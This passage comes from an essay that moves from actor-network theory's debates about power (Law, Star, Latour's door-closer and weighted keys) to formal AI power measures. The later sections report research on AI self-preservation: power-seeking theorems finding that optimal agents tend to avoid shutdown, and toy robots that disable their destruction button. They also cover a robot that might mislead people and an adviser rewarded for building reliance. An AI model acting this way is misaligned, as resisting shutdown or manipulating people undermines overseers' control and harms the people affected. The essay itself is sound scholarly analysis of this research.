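By 1991 critics, including Sandra Harding, had complained for years that writers in science and technology studies wrote little about class, race or gender. Law agreed that the criticism was at least partly fair. He offered the field's small size as a minor excuse, but traced the problem to its method, especially Latour's advice to "follow the actors", because an observer who follows someone closely tends to see the world as that person does.

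Law's example is a history of electric power by Thomas Hughes, who worked in a similar way to actor-network writers but was not one himself. Hughes followed Thomas Edison from the search for a light bulb to the cost of cables and then to the city councillors whose permission he needed, some of whom had ties to the gas industry. Edison brought councillors to his New Jersey laboratory and impressed them with electric lights strung around the site. Hughes learned from Edison that the engineering and the politics belonged together. But such a history tends to leave out whatever did not concern Edison, and Law doubts that Edison cared much about gender.

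Law saw a second bias in whom writers in the field chose to follow. They wanted to make great men seem less exceptional by showing the alliances that had made them great, but they kept studying great men. He thought this led towards "managerialism", in which every actor is an energetic organiser with a fair chance of success. People with few resources also have to patch their lives together from whatever they can get, and they often fail.

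The scallop study shows signs of both biases. Callon treats the researchers as the prime movers and says he included only actors they had invoked. His evidence came from documents and about twenty interviews with "leading protagonists". He notes that the researchers treated the fishermen as interchangeable, but he doesn't ask how the fishermen differed. He attributes the raid to the temptation of a miraculous catch. He doesn't say whether the raiders owned their boats or crewed them, or whether any had debts to pay that winter.

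These faults come from the choice of a starting point, not from the vocabulary. Another observer could have started on the quay, asked a deckhand to explain the raid, and used the terms interessement, enrolment and dissidence just as well. In any case, Callon did not follow a winner. Law thought writers in the field could correct these faults by studying victims as well as heroes and asking why their fates differed.

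The sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who taught with Law at Keele University, treats Latour and Callon's model in her chapter of Law's volume as one suited to managers and entrepreneurs. She opens with three people who each have several selves. An executive wears a hard hat on the factory floor, talks statistics in the boardroom and strips old furniture at weekends. An adolescent girl has split into several personalities under abuse. The writer Cherríe Moraga, a Chicana lesbian, writes about her white father for readers who find their identity in being brown, lesbian or feminist. All three have to combine things that don't fit together easily. Only the executive does so with little hardship, and the actor-network model describes only him well.

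Star's title mentions her own allergy to onions. When she asked for a hamburger without onions at McDonald's, she waited long after her friends had their food. The restaurant's network was stable for customers who eat onions. Her point is that a network can work smoothly and still disadvantage people who do not fit its standard. A claimant with three irregular jobs has the same difficulty with a benefits form that has room for one leaving date, even though the form's designers and other users see a system that works.

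At St Brieuc, the researchers' plan required fishermen to leave valuable scallops on the sea bed for years, which suits those who can afford to wait. Callon says the fishermen raided the scallops because they preferred immediate gain to a future reward. Following Star, we could ask which of them could have waited. They may all have been comfortable and greedy, but we can't tell from an account that follows the researchers.

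Star's criticism is the best of these because she accepts that networks make power and asks for whom a given network is stable. An observer can answer by finding the people who have to do extra work to use the network, or who cannot use it at all. They are easy to miss because reports contain little about people whom nobody has tried to enrol.

### The refusal of fixed structures

Some critics object to how actor-network theory describes society, not just to its choice of heroes. *What has become of critique* argues that a symmetrical, "horizontalist" description suits social structures particularly badly, and that actor-network writers have exaggerated how fluid society is at a time of lasting and growing inequality. It grants that sociologists often treat "society" as a thing that causes events, which is what Latour meant when he wrote that they "have mistaken the effect for the cause".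 Mladenović and Prodanović (2026), in *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power*, also find the theory underdeveloped on domination, although they value what it reveals about how people and devices interact.

The sociologist Steve Fuller (2000), in *Why Science Studies Has Never Been Critical of Science*, describes actor-network theory as little more than its theorists' strategic adaptation to changes around them, including the democratisation of expertise. This might help to explain why researchers at an engineering school wrote so much about engineers and so little about the people who lived with the results. It doesn't show that any particular description is wrong. Fuller is also using society to explain an intellectual position, which Callon set out to avoid.

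Law and Latour both answer the charge that the theory ignores power. Law wrote in his 1992 notes that it "is concerned with the mechanics of power". He proposed to analyse the great as one would anyone else, to find out how they made themselves different and how the rest of us colluded. In 1999 Latour explained that "network" meant the summing up of many interactions, through forms, devices and formulae, in one small and practical place, and had never meant a Society standing behind local events. The amphitheatre at Brest was such a place, and so is the desk where an official reads last month's suspensions as a single column of figures. In some ways these replies offer more than talk of structures does, because someone who wants to weaken an official's hold over claimants can do something about a form or a column of figures.

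The replies are less convincing about patterns that recur across many networks. If, in each of fifty benefits offices, people with irregular work lost their payments most often, an observer who followed one claim in each office would come back with fifty different stories, involving a tired caseworker here and an ambitious manager there. A critic would say that the stories left out the inequality. The actor-network writer could answer, probably correctly, that the offices must share something that produces the same result, perhaps a supplier's software or the same set of past claims, and that tracing it would explain more than the word "inequality" does.

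But the observer would have no reason to look for a shared cause until she had sorted the claimants in all fifty offices by type of work and counted who lost. If nobody in the offices uses that category, sorting by it would break Callon's third rule, which requires observers to use only the categories of the people they study. On this point the charge that the theory hides domination holds, though a less strict follower could still do the count.

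Mladenović and Prodanović propose joining the theory with critical social theory, which studies domination in order to reduce it. Actor-network writers will worry that this approach assumes the answer, so that an observer who expects class or race to explain the suspensions will find that they do. The risk is smaller if she uses such categories only to decide where to look. She could count suspensions by type of work, find the gap, and then trace what produces it through the forms, software and staff of several offices. If she traced it to the form's single box for a leaving date, Callon could accept the explanation, though his rule would not have led her to it.

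## How devices and texts take over action

Actor-network writers use the term delegation for handing a task to a device or a text. People sometimes take a task back. A benefits form, for example, saves an official the effort of asking each claimant about his work and deciding what to write down. But if the form has only one box for the date a claimant left a job, it can cause trouble for people who have left more than one, long after the person who designed it has changed jobs. The form also makes it easy to forget that somebody decided to allow for only one date.

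### The porter and the door-closer

Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992) starts with a notice he saw one freezing February on a door at a centre for the history of science in Paris: "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". The groom was an automatic door-closer whose spring had failed.

Latour suggests that we can see what a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, they would have to knock a hole in the wall each time they went in and brick it up behind them. Hinges reduce this work to a gentle push, but visitors forget to push the door shut. The centre could try to train every visitor, or it could hire a porter and train only him. But it would have to pay the porter, and he might still wander off after two reliable months, whereas hinges need only oil once a carpenter has fitted them.

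A strong spring can replace the paid porter who closes a door, but it slams the door. People who work in the building learn to go through quickly and well apart, while visitors get bloody noses. Latour borrows Akrich's word "prescription" for the behaviour that a device imposes on its users. A hydraulic piston stops the slamming by storing energy from whoever opens the door and releasing it slowly. But everyone then has to push hard enough to charge the piston, which Latour's small nephews and grandmother could not do and people carrying parcels found difficult.

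The door-closer took over only part of the porter's work, because a porter could also see who was coming and hold the door for them. It was much better than a hole in the wall but a rather poor substitute for an attentive porter. Collins had warned about thought experiments of this kind. Latour conceded in a note that they have dangers, and said he used them only to outline his vocabulary. He also noted that work can be delegated from machines back to people, since robotics specialists had given up on total automation after learning that people do many tasks better.

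### The user a design presupposes

The hydraulic door-closer suits an adult with strong arms and free hands. Akrich used the word "script" for the role that a design gives its users, including the abilities they must have. She developed the idea in "The De-Scription of Technical Objects" (1992). Lancaster University's *actor network resource alphabetical list* (2000) describes the work as a study of electrification in the third world and of how people there came to attribute abilities to devices and agencies.

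An observer can work out a device's script by writing its requirements as commands, such as "push hard" and "keep walking". Users may not follow the script. Latour compares engineers with authors, who write for an imagined reader and cannot stop the actual one from skipping half the pages. A driver can drive through a red light, and a salesman can put his foot in the door. Scripts also rely on what people learned earlier. Hardly anyone reads the manual before driving an unfamiliar car, because they already know most of what it contains.

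The script of the benefits form requires a claimant who can read the language, remembers dates and has left only one job. Its designer may have written it that way without thinking, because she had always had one job at a time. An observer can learn from the form whom it suits, but would have to ask the designer or find her notes to learn whether anybody intended this.

### From a request to a metal weight

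In *Technology is society made durable*, Latour (1991) describes a hotel manager whose guests take their room keys with them when they go out for the day. At first, only the manager wants the keys left at the desk. He asks guests to leave them there, then puts up a sign, and finally attaches a heavy metal weight to each key. More guests comply as he adds these measures, and once the weights are on, almost all do. Latour gives no figures for compliance at each step.

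Latour uses the term "program of action" for what the manager wants guests to do and the steps that get them to do it. Anything guests do that defeats it is a counter-program (Latour's own word is "anti-program"). Some guests forget to return their keys, and some cannot read the sign. If a guest broke the ring that joins the key to the weight, the manager could have the ring soldered. He could also post a guard at every exit to search people, but he would probably lose his customers, so he accepts losing a few keys.

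Guests hand in a weighted key more to get rid of the lump in their pockets than to obey the manager. Latour's translation model of commands also covers this case, except that a piece of metal now helps people pass the command along. The weight works even on a tired guest who doesn't speak the language, whereas the sign worked only on guests who could read it and cared about the request.

Latour imagines a hotel manager who decides that the weights on the keys make the sign unnecessary, so he stops asking guests to leave their keys and relies on the weights alone. His guests carry key and weight around the city. The weight is a nuisance, but guests will only leave it at the desk if they know they can. Latour concludes that power belongs to the whole chain of people and things rather than to any one of them.

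He also writes that "Domination is never a capital that can be stored in a bank". The weights fit Law's view of stored power better, because they keep working while the manager is asleep. The idea of a chain leaves out the manager's ability to remove the weights whenever he likes, which gives him control over the arrangement that the guests and the metal lack.

Berlin locksmiths made a key with two identical ends. After unlocking the front door, a tenant cannot pull the key out. She has to push it through to the other side, go in, and lock the door behind her to get it back. The counter-program is to turn the lock while the door is open, but then the door cannot close and, as Latour points out, even a dog can get in.

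### Guns and bombers

The weighted key changes what guests do on their way out, but not what they want from their day. In "A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans", a chapter of *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) asks whether devices can also change what people want. He gives four meanings to "technical mediation", his term for what devices contribute to action: a change of goals, the joining of several actors in one action, the closing of many parts into a black box, and the delegation of an order to another material.

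Latour illustrates the change of goals with the American argument about gun control. Campaigners for control say that guns kill people, meaning that a gun can turn a good citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, and that a gun only speeds up what a bad citizen would have done anyway. Latour thinks both sides are wrong to treat the characters of people and guns as fixed. In his account, the person and the gun together form a new actor, which may have a new goal. Someone who wanted only to injure an enemy picks up a gun and now wants to kill him. The gun changes too, from an object in a drawer to a weapon pointed at somebody. Latour infers that the person and the gun share responsibility for the killing, though his argument shows only that both contributed to it.

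Latour offers no actual shooting in which a goal changed like this. Perhaps the man wanted to hurt his enemy all along, and the gun changed the outcome, but not his goal, by making the injury fatal. To decide, we would have to know what he would have settled for without a gun, or whether the death horrified him. Latour may be right about some shootings, but we can't tell what a man wanted just from the fact that he was holding a gun.

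Latour's claim about joint action is easier to accept. When a chimpanzee sharpens a stick and uses it to get a banana, Latour says the chimpanzee and the stick reach the banana together. Flying likewise takes airports and launch pads as well as pilots and planes, so he writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies". The wording is odd, but neither a bomber nor its pilot can take off without fuel and a runway.

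Latour still lets an observer name one actor as the prime mover, provided that she includes the others when she explains the action. He gives no rule for choosing, and it is easy to choose wrongly. In the door-closer chapter, he describes a sixteenth-century meat roaster in the hospital at Beaune, on which a little mechanical man called le Petit Bertrand seems to turn the spit. A hidden stone actually drives the spit after the cook has wound up the roaster.

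A caseworker who clicks "suspend" on every claim above 70 differs from Petit Bertrand, the little man on the spit, though she might look like his counterpart in the benefits office. The spit would turn without him, but the office doesn't suspend a claim until she clicks. Comparing what happens with and without each participant would show that the cook, the stone and the manager who set the threshold also make a difference, but it wouldn't rank them.

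### What happens when a device breaks down

When an overhead projector fails during a lecture, it turns from one thing into many parts, like Law's television, as people gather round to adjust a lens or tighten a bulb. Latour draws this as seven steps that an assembly can go through in either direction. At one end, the parts are unrelated, and the wood is still in the forest. At the other, they count as one thing, or as nothing because nobody notices them.

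Designers and owners also decide who may open a black box. Anyone may add paper to the photocopiers that Latour describes in the door-closer chapter, but a homemade label reserves the toner for the secretary, another gives a number for the technical staff, and seals warn against touching high-voltage parts. At the benefits office, the claimant sees a letter, the caseworker sees a score, and only the developers see how the program calculated it.

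A breakdown leads people to look inside a device only if somebody notices it. Everyone in a lecture hall can see that the projector has gone dark, but when a program gives a man a score of 74 because he mistyped a date, the screen looks the same as it would if he had committed fraud. After the space shuttle exploded, inspectors and engineers could retrieve tens of thousands of pages of drafts and orders because NASA, the American space agency, had kept them. An office that keeps the score but no record of how the program arrived at it makes the program harder to examine.

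### An order in concrete

Latour illustrates the last of his four meanings with a speed bump on a university campus, which the French call a sleeping policeman. Drivers who would ignore a sign about student safety slow down to protect their car's suspension. The chancellor sees the cars slowing and doesn't mind why. The engineers have left, but their order stays in force day and night. Latour insists that the bump is more than matter, because the wishes of engineers, chancellors and lawmakers went into it.

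A policeman could use his judgement and wave an ambulance through, but a speed bump slows it like any other car. In the notes to the door-closer chapter, Latour quotes a 1988 newspaper report that the Danish police had put cardboard officers beside notorious stretches of road and planned to replace them with real ones from time to time. According to the headline, the cardboard officers had cut speeding by a third. A cardboard officer slows only drivers who have a real one in mind, whereas a bump also slows drivers who are thinking only about their cars, and they cannot talk their way past it. The bump takes some discretion from drivers and from whoever would have stood at the roadside, but very little from the chancellor, because the university can dig it up.

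### Counting the allies

In the hotel-key chapter, Latour argues that a chain is more real the longer it is, from the point of view of the person trying to hold it together, which suggests measuring a chain by its length. He draws the story on two axes, one for the elements the manager has tied together and the other for the successive versions of the manager's program. In *A Note on Socio-Technical Graphs*, Latour, Mauguin and Teil (1992) developed such diagrams into a method and calculated indices from them.

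Suppose an observer counts four elements for each of two managers: the manager, the keys, the spoken request and the sign. The first manager adds the weights, and the guests join as a single group, which makes six. The second adds the weights but drops the request and the sign, and the guests do not join, which leaves three.

| Index | Calculation | Manager who keeps the request and sign | Manager who drops them |
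|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | new elements ÷ all elements now | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Reality | elements kept ÷ elements in the previous version | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Yield | elements now ÷ all elements recruited so far | 6/6 = 1 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

A high index of negotiation means the project is still changing a great deal. Here it doesn't distinguish the two managers, but the other two indices do. A yield of 1 means the manager has kept everything he recruited, while a yield near 0 means he has tried many allies and kept hardly any. If the second manager also gives up, only the keys and weights remain, and the yield falls to 2/5, or 0.4.

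The results depend on what the observer counts as one element. Suppose the hotel has 100 guests, of whom 20 obey the sign and 95, including those 20, hand in a weighted key. If she counts them one by one, the first manager's chain grows from 24 elements to 100, of which 76 are new. His index of negotiation is then 0.76 instead of 0.33, although nothing in the hotel has changed. To use the indices, actor-network writers have to set boundaries around an actor, as researchers do before they calculate empowerment. Latour otherwise refuses to set such boundaries.

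Latour divided the historian R. Jenkins's account of the Kodak camera into 36 versions to show that one can weigh the effect of mere packaging, such as the name "Kodak". In version 30, the name is one actor alongside twenty-three others, and in version 31 the name brings in only one new actor. But his table gives that new actor as the camera's "triumphant reception", so the result depends on counting an enthusiastic public as a single item.

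A reviewer of the 1992 article, later identified as W. Bernard Carlson, objected that counting cannot explain success, since American Bell, a relatively small company, had beaten Western Union with a few unassailable patents. Latour and his colleagues replied that the patents tied Bell to the whole legal system, which made its chain the longer one. Spinuzzi (2003), in *Reading:: Social Studies of Science v22 (1993)*, calls this an escape hatch, because a critic could find further networks behind Western Union just as easily. Spinuzzi's objection seems decisive against using length to explain who wins, because an observer who can extend a chain after learning the result will always find that the winner's was longer.

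The graphs are more useful for comparing different people's accounts of the same events, which is what Latour said they were for in his reply to Carlson and his co-author Michael Gorman. They can also be used to spot black boxes, by the rule that elements which stay together through successive versions can count as one. *The Hume Machine* (Latour and Teil, 1995) describes another attempt at measurement, a prototype workstation based on how often words occur together in texts. But in the 1999 projector passage, Latour asks how many actants are really there and writes that the philosophy of technology we need has "little use for arithmetic".

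### Whether a device adds a goal

Latour writes that nonhuman actants can have goals, which he says engineers prefer to call functions. The difference matters for control, because a function is what somebody made or uses a thing for. By that standard, people gave the door-closer its goal of keeping the door shut. It also kept out small children, but nobody intended that. A device can therefore do more than its designer wanted without having a goal of its own.

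Devices can also change what their designers want. George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, first sold dry glass plates and hoped to interest serious photographers in roll film. They turned it down because it was worse than plates. By the late 1880s he was selling a 25-dollar camera, loaded for 100 exposures, to amateurs who only had to press the button while his company did the developing. Latour uses the story to show that Eastman worked out his interests as he went along rather than carrying out a finished plan. But Eastman still chose the new market. The poor film gave him a reason to look for one, and he could have gone back to plates.

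One way to test whether something has a goal is to block its way and see whether it tries another. The hotel manager passes, having tried something else when the sign failed, but the weights just stay on the keys when guests carry them off. A thermostat passes to a small extent, since it runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window, though it cannot close the window. By this test the door-closer, the gun and the speed bump have no goals, so an observer has to look to people to find out what they are for.

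The benefits program is harder to classify. Suppose its developers decide that using the leaving date is unfair, delete it, and retrain the program on the same past claims. The new version may give more weight to another answer that correlates with the leaving date, such as the number of past employers, and the man may still score 74. The developers set the target and can change it, so in that sense the goal is theirs. But none of them chose this way of reaching it, and they might not notice unless they checked.

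## How formal measures assign power to a single agent

An AI researcher can measure the power of the benefits program, or of the caseworker who reads its scores, without deciding whether either has a goal. She first chooses one of them as the agent. She can then calculate its empowerment, which depends on how many different results it could bring about and detect, or average how well it would do at many possible goals.

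### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of an agent's options, in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because they like to have options. Klyubin and his colleagues thought that animals might use their options as a guide in a similar way, since an animal cannot work out how each move affects its chances of survival. They wanted a measure that would apply equally to money in a bank account, rank in a group of chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium.

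To calculate it, a researcher treats the agent's surroundings as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent's actions go in at one end, and what it later senses comes out at the other. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The mutual information between the action A and the later reading S is the uncertainty about the reading, H(S), minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action, H(S | A):

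I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Suppose a caseworker has a "pay" button and a "suspend" button that always work, and she presses each half the time. An onlooker is one bit uncertain about what her screen will show next. Nothing remains uncertain once the onlooker knows which button she pressed, so the mutual information is one bit. If she always pressed "suspend", it would be zero. To measure what she could do, rather than what she does, the researcher takes the highest value over every possible way of choosing actions, p(a):

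empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. The researcher also has to work out what would happen if she set the action herself, because observation alone is not enough. A high score may lead both to a click on "suspend" and to a warning letter, so the click and the letter are correlated although neither causes the other. Latour's use of trials to test whether something is an actor also guards against mistaking correlation for causation.

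When every action has exactly one result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated agent on a grid of squares that can move north, south, east or west, or do nothing. If a wall blocks its move, it stays where it is. In the open it can end up on five different squares, so its empowerment for one move is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can end up on only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

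Empowerment grows with the number of moves. In five moves across open ground the agent could reach 61 squares, which gives 5.93 bits. Klyubin and his colleagues mapped a maze of 10 by 10 squares, where five-move empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) in the most cramped places to 5.52 bits (about 46) in the best. With a hundred moves, the agent could have reached every square from every other, so empowerment would have been the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues use the term "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for this situation, in which an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

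Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. If the agent can push a box but cannot sense it, the box adds nothing to its empowerment. Adding a sensor for the box raises the agent's empowerment near the box, even though the agent can do nothing it couldn't do before. An agent with low empowerment can therefore still have a large effect on other people. For example, if the benefits program sends out scores and never receives information about what happens next, its empowerment is zero, even if caseworkers suspend thousands of payments because of those scores.

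An agent's power also depends on some of what it knows. Suppose the caseworker's software swaps her two buttons on half of all days without telling her. Her empowerment on any given day is one bit, but it is zero when calculated from what she knows. If the buttons stay fixed, not knowing why the man's score is high doesn't reduce her empowerment, because she still knows which button pays.

### Averaging over goals

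Empowerment gives the same weight to every result the agent can tell apart, including results that nobody would want. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, instead asked how well an agent could do if somebody handed it a goal at random. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives each state of the world a number. D is the distribution from which they draw the goals, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. V*(s) is the highest total of discounted rewards that the agent could expect from state s if it acted perfectly. They define

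POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R drawn from D of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and cannot change that. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose D gives each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down for good stays in one state, and its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can stay put or move to one other state and remain there gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With three such states to choose from it gets 3/4, and with five it gets 5/6, so the ranking matches that of one-move empowerment on the grid. But the grid agent can keep walking, and Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step back and forth between two states, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and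 1. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, stepping into a corner therefore lowers its POWER by at most 0.01.

Turner and colleagues devised POWER to examine a claim by Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power whatever their goals. For any given goal, Turner's team shuffles which states receive which rewards and counts how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and only one of these states carries a reward. In two of the three possible placements of the reward, the agent does best to avoid being switched off.

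Their theorem extends this counting to much larger environments. If the options after one choice include a copy of the options after another, the first choice is best for at least as many of the shuffled goals as the second. It follows that the best policy for an agent maximising its long-run average reward usually avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is best under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

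The proofs cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents following such policies would gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power from others.

### The choice of goals

The results depend on D, the distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if D contains only the goal of being switched off, the off state has the most POWER. Counting shuffled goals avoids choosing one distribution, but it weights each shuffled version equally, and people who build AI systems do not pick rewards by shuffling. Turner and colleagues concede this, adding that even careful designers may find it hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward seeking power.

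Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges and considers how far they support fears of an AI catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but argues that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing a good deal about its final goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach a goal, since agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one.

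That last objection concerns predictions of behaviour, so POWER could still be a good measure even if the objection succeeded. Tarsney's objection affects the measure itself. The formula gives an exact answer for a given set of goals D, but somebody has to decide which goals to include. If the goals concern what happens to one man's housing claim, the caseworker may have more POWER than the manager. If they concern how many claims the office suspends each month, the manager has more.

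Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, regards the assumed distribution of goals as the known weak point of the theorems and does not use one. He ranks one position above another only if a person in the first could bring about every future that a person in the second could. This ranking holds whatever people want, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it does not rank someone rich but housebound against someone poor but mobile, because each can do things that the other cannot.

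### Measuring the power that people keep

Recent work uses such measures for people who deal with AI systems. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that designers build an AI system, which they call the robot, to increase people's power without guessing what any particular person wants. For each goal that a person might have, the robot estimates the probability C that they would reach it if they tried, given their habits, their mistakes and what others do. It then calculates

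power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of C^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, preferably 2, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 1² + 1² = 2 and a power of one bit. Suppose instead that she can only choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin has its own two prizes. She can then reach any of four prizes with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and her power is zero. Her empowerment would be one bit in both cases, because one can always tell her choice from the outcome.

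A person's mistakes also lower this number, though they would not lower her empowerment. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the robot would therefore stop adding options to a menu once the person began to choose badly among them. It would also sometimes ask her to confirm a command, typically once if she gives the wrong command 10% of the time and values later results nearly as much as immediate ones.

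The 2026 paper also combines many people's power in one total, designed to keep the robot from offsetting one person's loss of all power with gains to others. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the total penalizes inequality. When ξ = 1, taking someone's last bit of power outweighs any gain to one other person who started with one bit. When ξ = 3, it outweighs any gains to seven such people.

In their toy models, the robot would usually let people pause it, but would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help for good. They also suggest, without a formal analysis, that the robot might mislead people about one another if that helped them cooperate, or that its own power might grow more than that of the people it served. Neither the toy models nor these conjectures show how a real system would treat people.

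Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how this goal-based power relates to empowerment. They add a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happened. They prove that the quantities always come in this order:

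floor set by goal-based power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information that the person's actual behaviour passes on ≤ empowerment

The lower bound holds because an observer who sees people reach their goals can often tell what those goals were, so the more reliably people succeed, the more their behaviour must reveal about their goals. The upper bound holds because people can't reveal more through their actions than those actions could carry. For this comparison, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broad form of empowerment that lets the person react to events along the way and counts the whole sequence of states, not just the last reading.

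The order does not work in reverse, as two examples show. In the first, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and the robot can unlock either the goals themselves or seven switches unrelated to any goal. In the second, a person has two possible goals, and the controls either work properly or are swapped, so that trying for one goal brings about the other.

| Arrangement | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the goal |
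|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, goals blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Goals work, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Controls work properly | at least 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% |
| Controls swapped | at least 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0% |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches. One that maximised goal revelation could not distinguish the working controls from the swapped ones. An office that gave claimants a website full of settings, none of which affected their payments, would also score well on empowerment.

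Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states, with eight actions and five outcomes in each state. The order held in all 50,000 states. On average, people had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation, and the guaranteed floor was 0.274 bits. But the same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation in only 57.8% of the environments, even though the simulations left out both irrelevant switches and swapped controls.

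For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second lower bound that an operator could calculate from logs. The calculation uses how often people get what they were trying for and how many of the possible goals an average session satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. If people have four possible goals, succeed 90% of the time, and satisfy one goal per session on average, the lower bound is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. The operator still has to know what each person was trying to do, which benefits offices seldom record. They would use the figure only for monitoring, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

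The paper states that the language model Claude derived the mathematics and drafted the text, and that its authors used other AI sessions to look for errors. The small examples are easy to check by hand, and the proof relies on standard results in information theory, but the longer proofs deserve independent checking. The results assume that everyone can see the full state of the world, that the list of goals is right, and that the robot's model of the person is accurate.

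### How everyone else disappears into the environment

In Turner and colleagues' model, a function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and one agent's action. T does not take a second agent's action as an input, so if other people affect what happens next, the researcher has to build their behaviour into the probabilities.

In the work of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues one can watch this happen. Their full model has two agents, a person and a robot, and the next state depends on both their actions. Before they calculate the person's empowerment, they average over what the robot does:

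P(next state | state, person's action) = sum over the robot's actions of [P(robot's action | state) × P(next state | state, both actions)]

The robot's action appears on the right side of this equation but not on the left. After this step, the robot is part of how the world responds to the person.

Suppose a supervisor reviews each payment a caseworker makes despite a high score, and reverses half of them. In the full model, the result depends on what both of them do. After averaging over the supervisor's decisions, "pay" leads to payment with probability 1/2, while "suspend" always leads to suspension. The caseworker's empowerment falls from one bit to 0.32. It would also be 0.32 bits if there were no supervisor and a faulty server lost half of her payments, because the probabilities would be the same.

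Callon also describes supervisors and servers in one vocabulary, but he keeps both in his account, so a reader can ask what each did. The formula merges them into a single probability of 1/2. The caseworker could try to persuade the supervisor, who could also decide to stop reversing payments, but a server can't be persuaded or make decisions. A researcher could add persuasion to the caseworker's list of actions and the supervisor's opinion of her to the state, but only if the researcher already knew that these mattered. The manager's threshold of 70 is likewise built into the probabilities, as fixed as a wall on the grid.

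In return for this loss, the researcher gets a number she can compare. The fall from 1 bit to 0.32 shows how much the review reduces the caseworker's power, and an office could use it to choose between two designs. Averaging over other agents also lets a designer give a machine an objective it can calculate, as Heitzig and Potham do. They average over other people as well as the robot, using a model of how each would behave under different possible goals.

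The comparisons are less reliable when several people's power is involved. Salge and colleagues report that when agents share an environment, one can sometimes gain empowerment only by reducing another's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of randomly generated environments. To measure the bystander's empowerment, the researcher has to do a second calculation with the bystander as the agent and the first person as part of the environment.

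Adding up individuals' power can misstate the power they have together. Suppose a payment needs signatures from two caseworkers, and each signs half the time. Measured one at a time, with the other's choices averaged out, each has 0.32 bits of power, for a total of 0.64. If they agreed on what to do, they could pay or suspend any claim, which is one bit. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest defining power for every group of people as well as for individuals. They leave for future work how far people can influence one another's power.

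Oberman models one other agent separately from the environment. This agent is an AI adviser that can only send messages to a person, who follows its advice some fraction of the time. He measures the person's power by what she could guarantee herself whatever messages the adviser sent, assuming that she completely ignores any advice she doesn't follow. Modelling the adviser separately also lets him ask what it would gain by making her rely on it more. In his worked example, the best strategy for an adviser rewarded for her approval never builds up her reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen. Averaging over the adviser's messages at the start would have fixed its behaviour and hidden this change.

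### What the formula requires of an agent

None of these formulas requires the agent to be human or to intend anything. To calculate empowerment, a researcher needs only a list of actions, a list of later readings and the probabilities that connect them. The formula for human power also needs a model of how the agent would behave under different goals, but anyone could supply one for a company. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about who counts as human when such systems deal with very large populations, which the formula cannot settle.

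Researchers still have to draw up the lists, and they can disagree about where an agent ends. But suppose they agree that the benefits program and the caseworker are separate agents, and agree to count changes to the claim as results whether or not the program receives news of them. If the caseworker always follows the score, the program can cause the man's payment by giving a score below 70 or its suspension by giving one above 70, so it has one bit. The caseworker also has one bit over the same payment, because the formula counts what she could do, and she could press either button. The two numbers are therefore not shares of one total and can't show how the program and the caseworker divide control.

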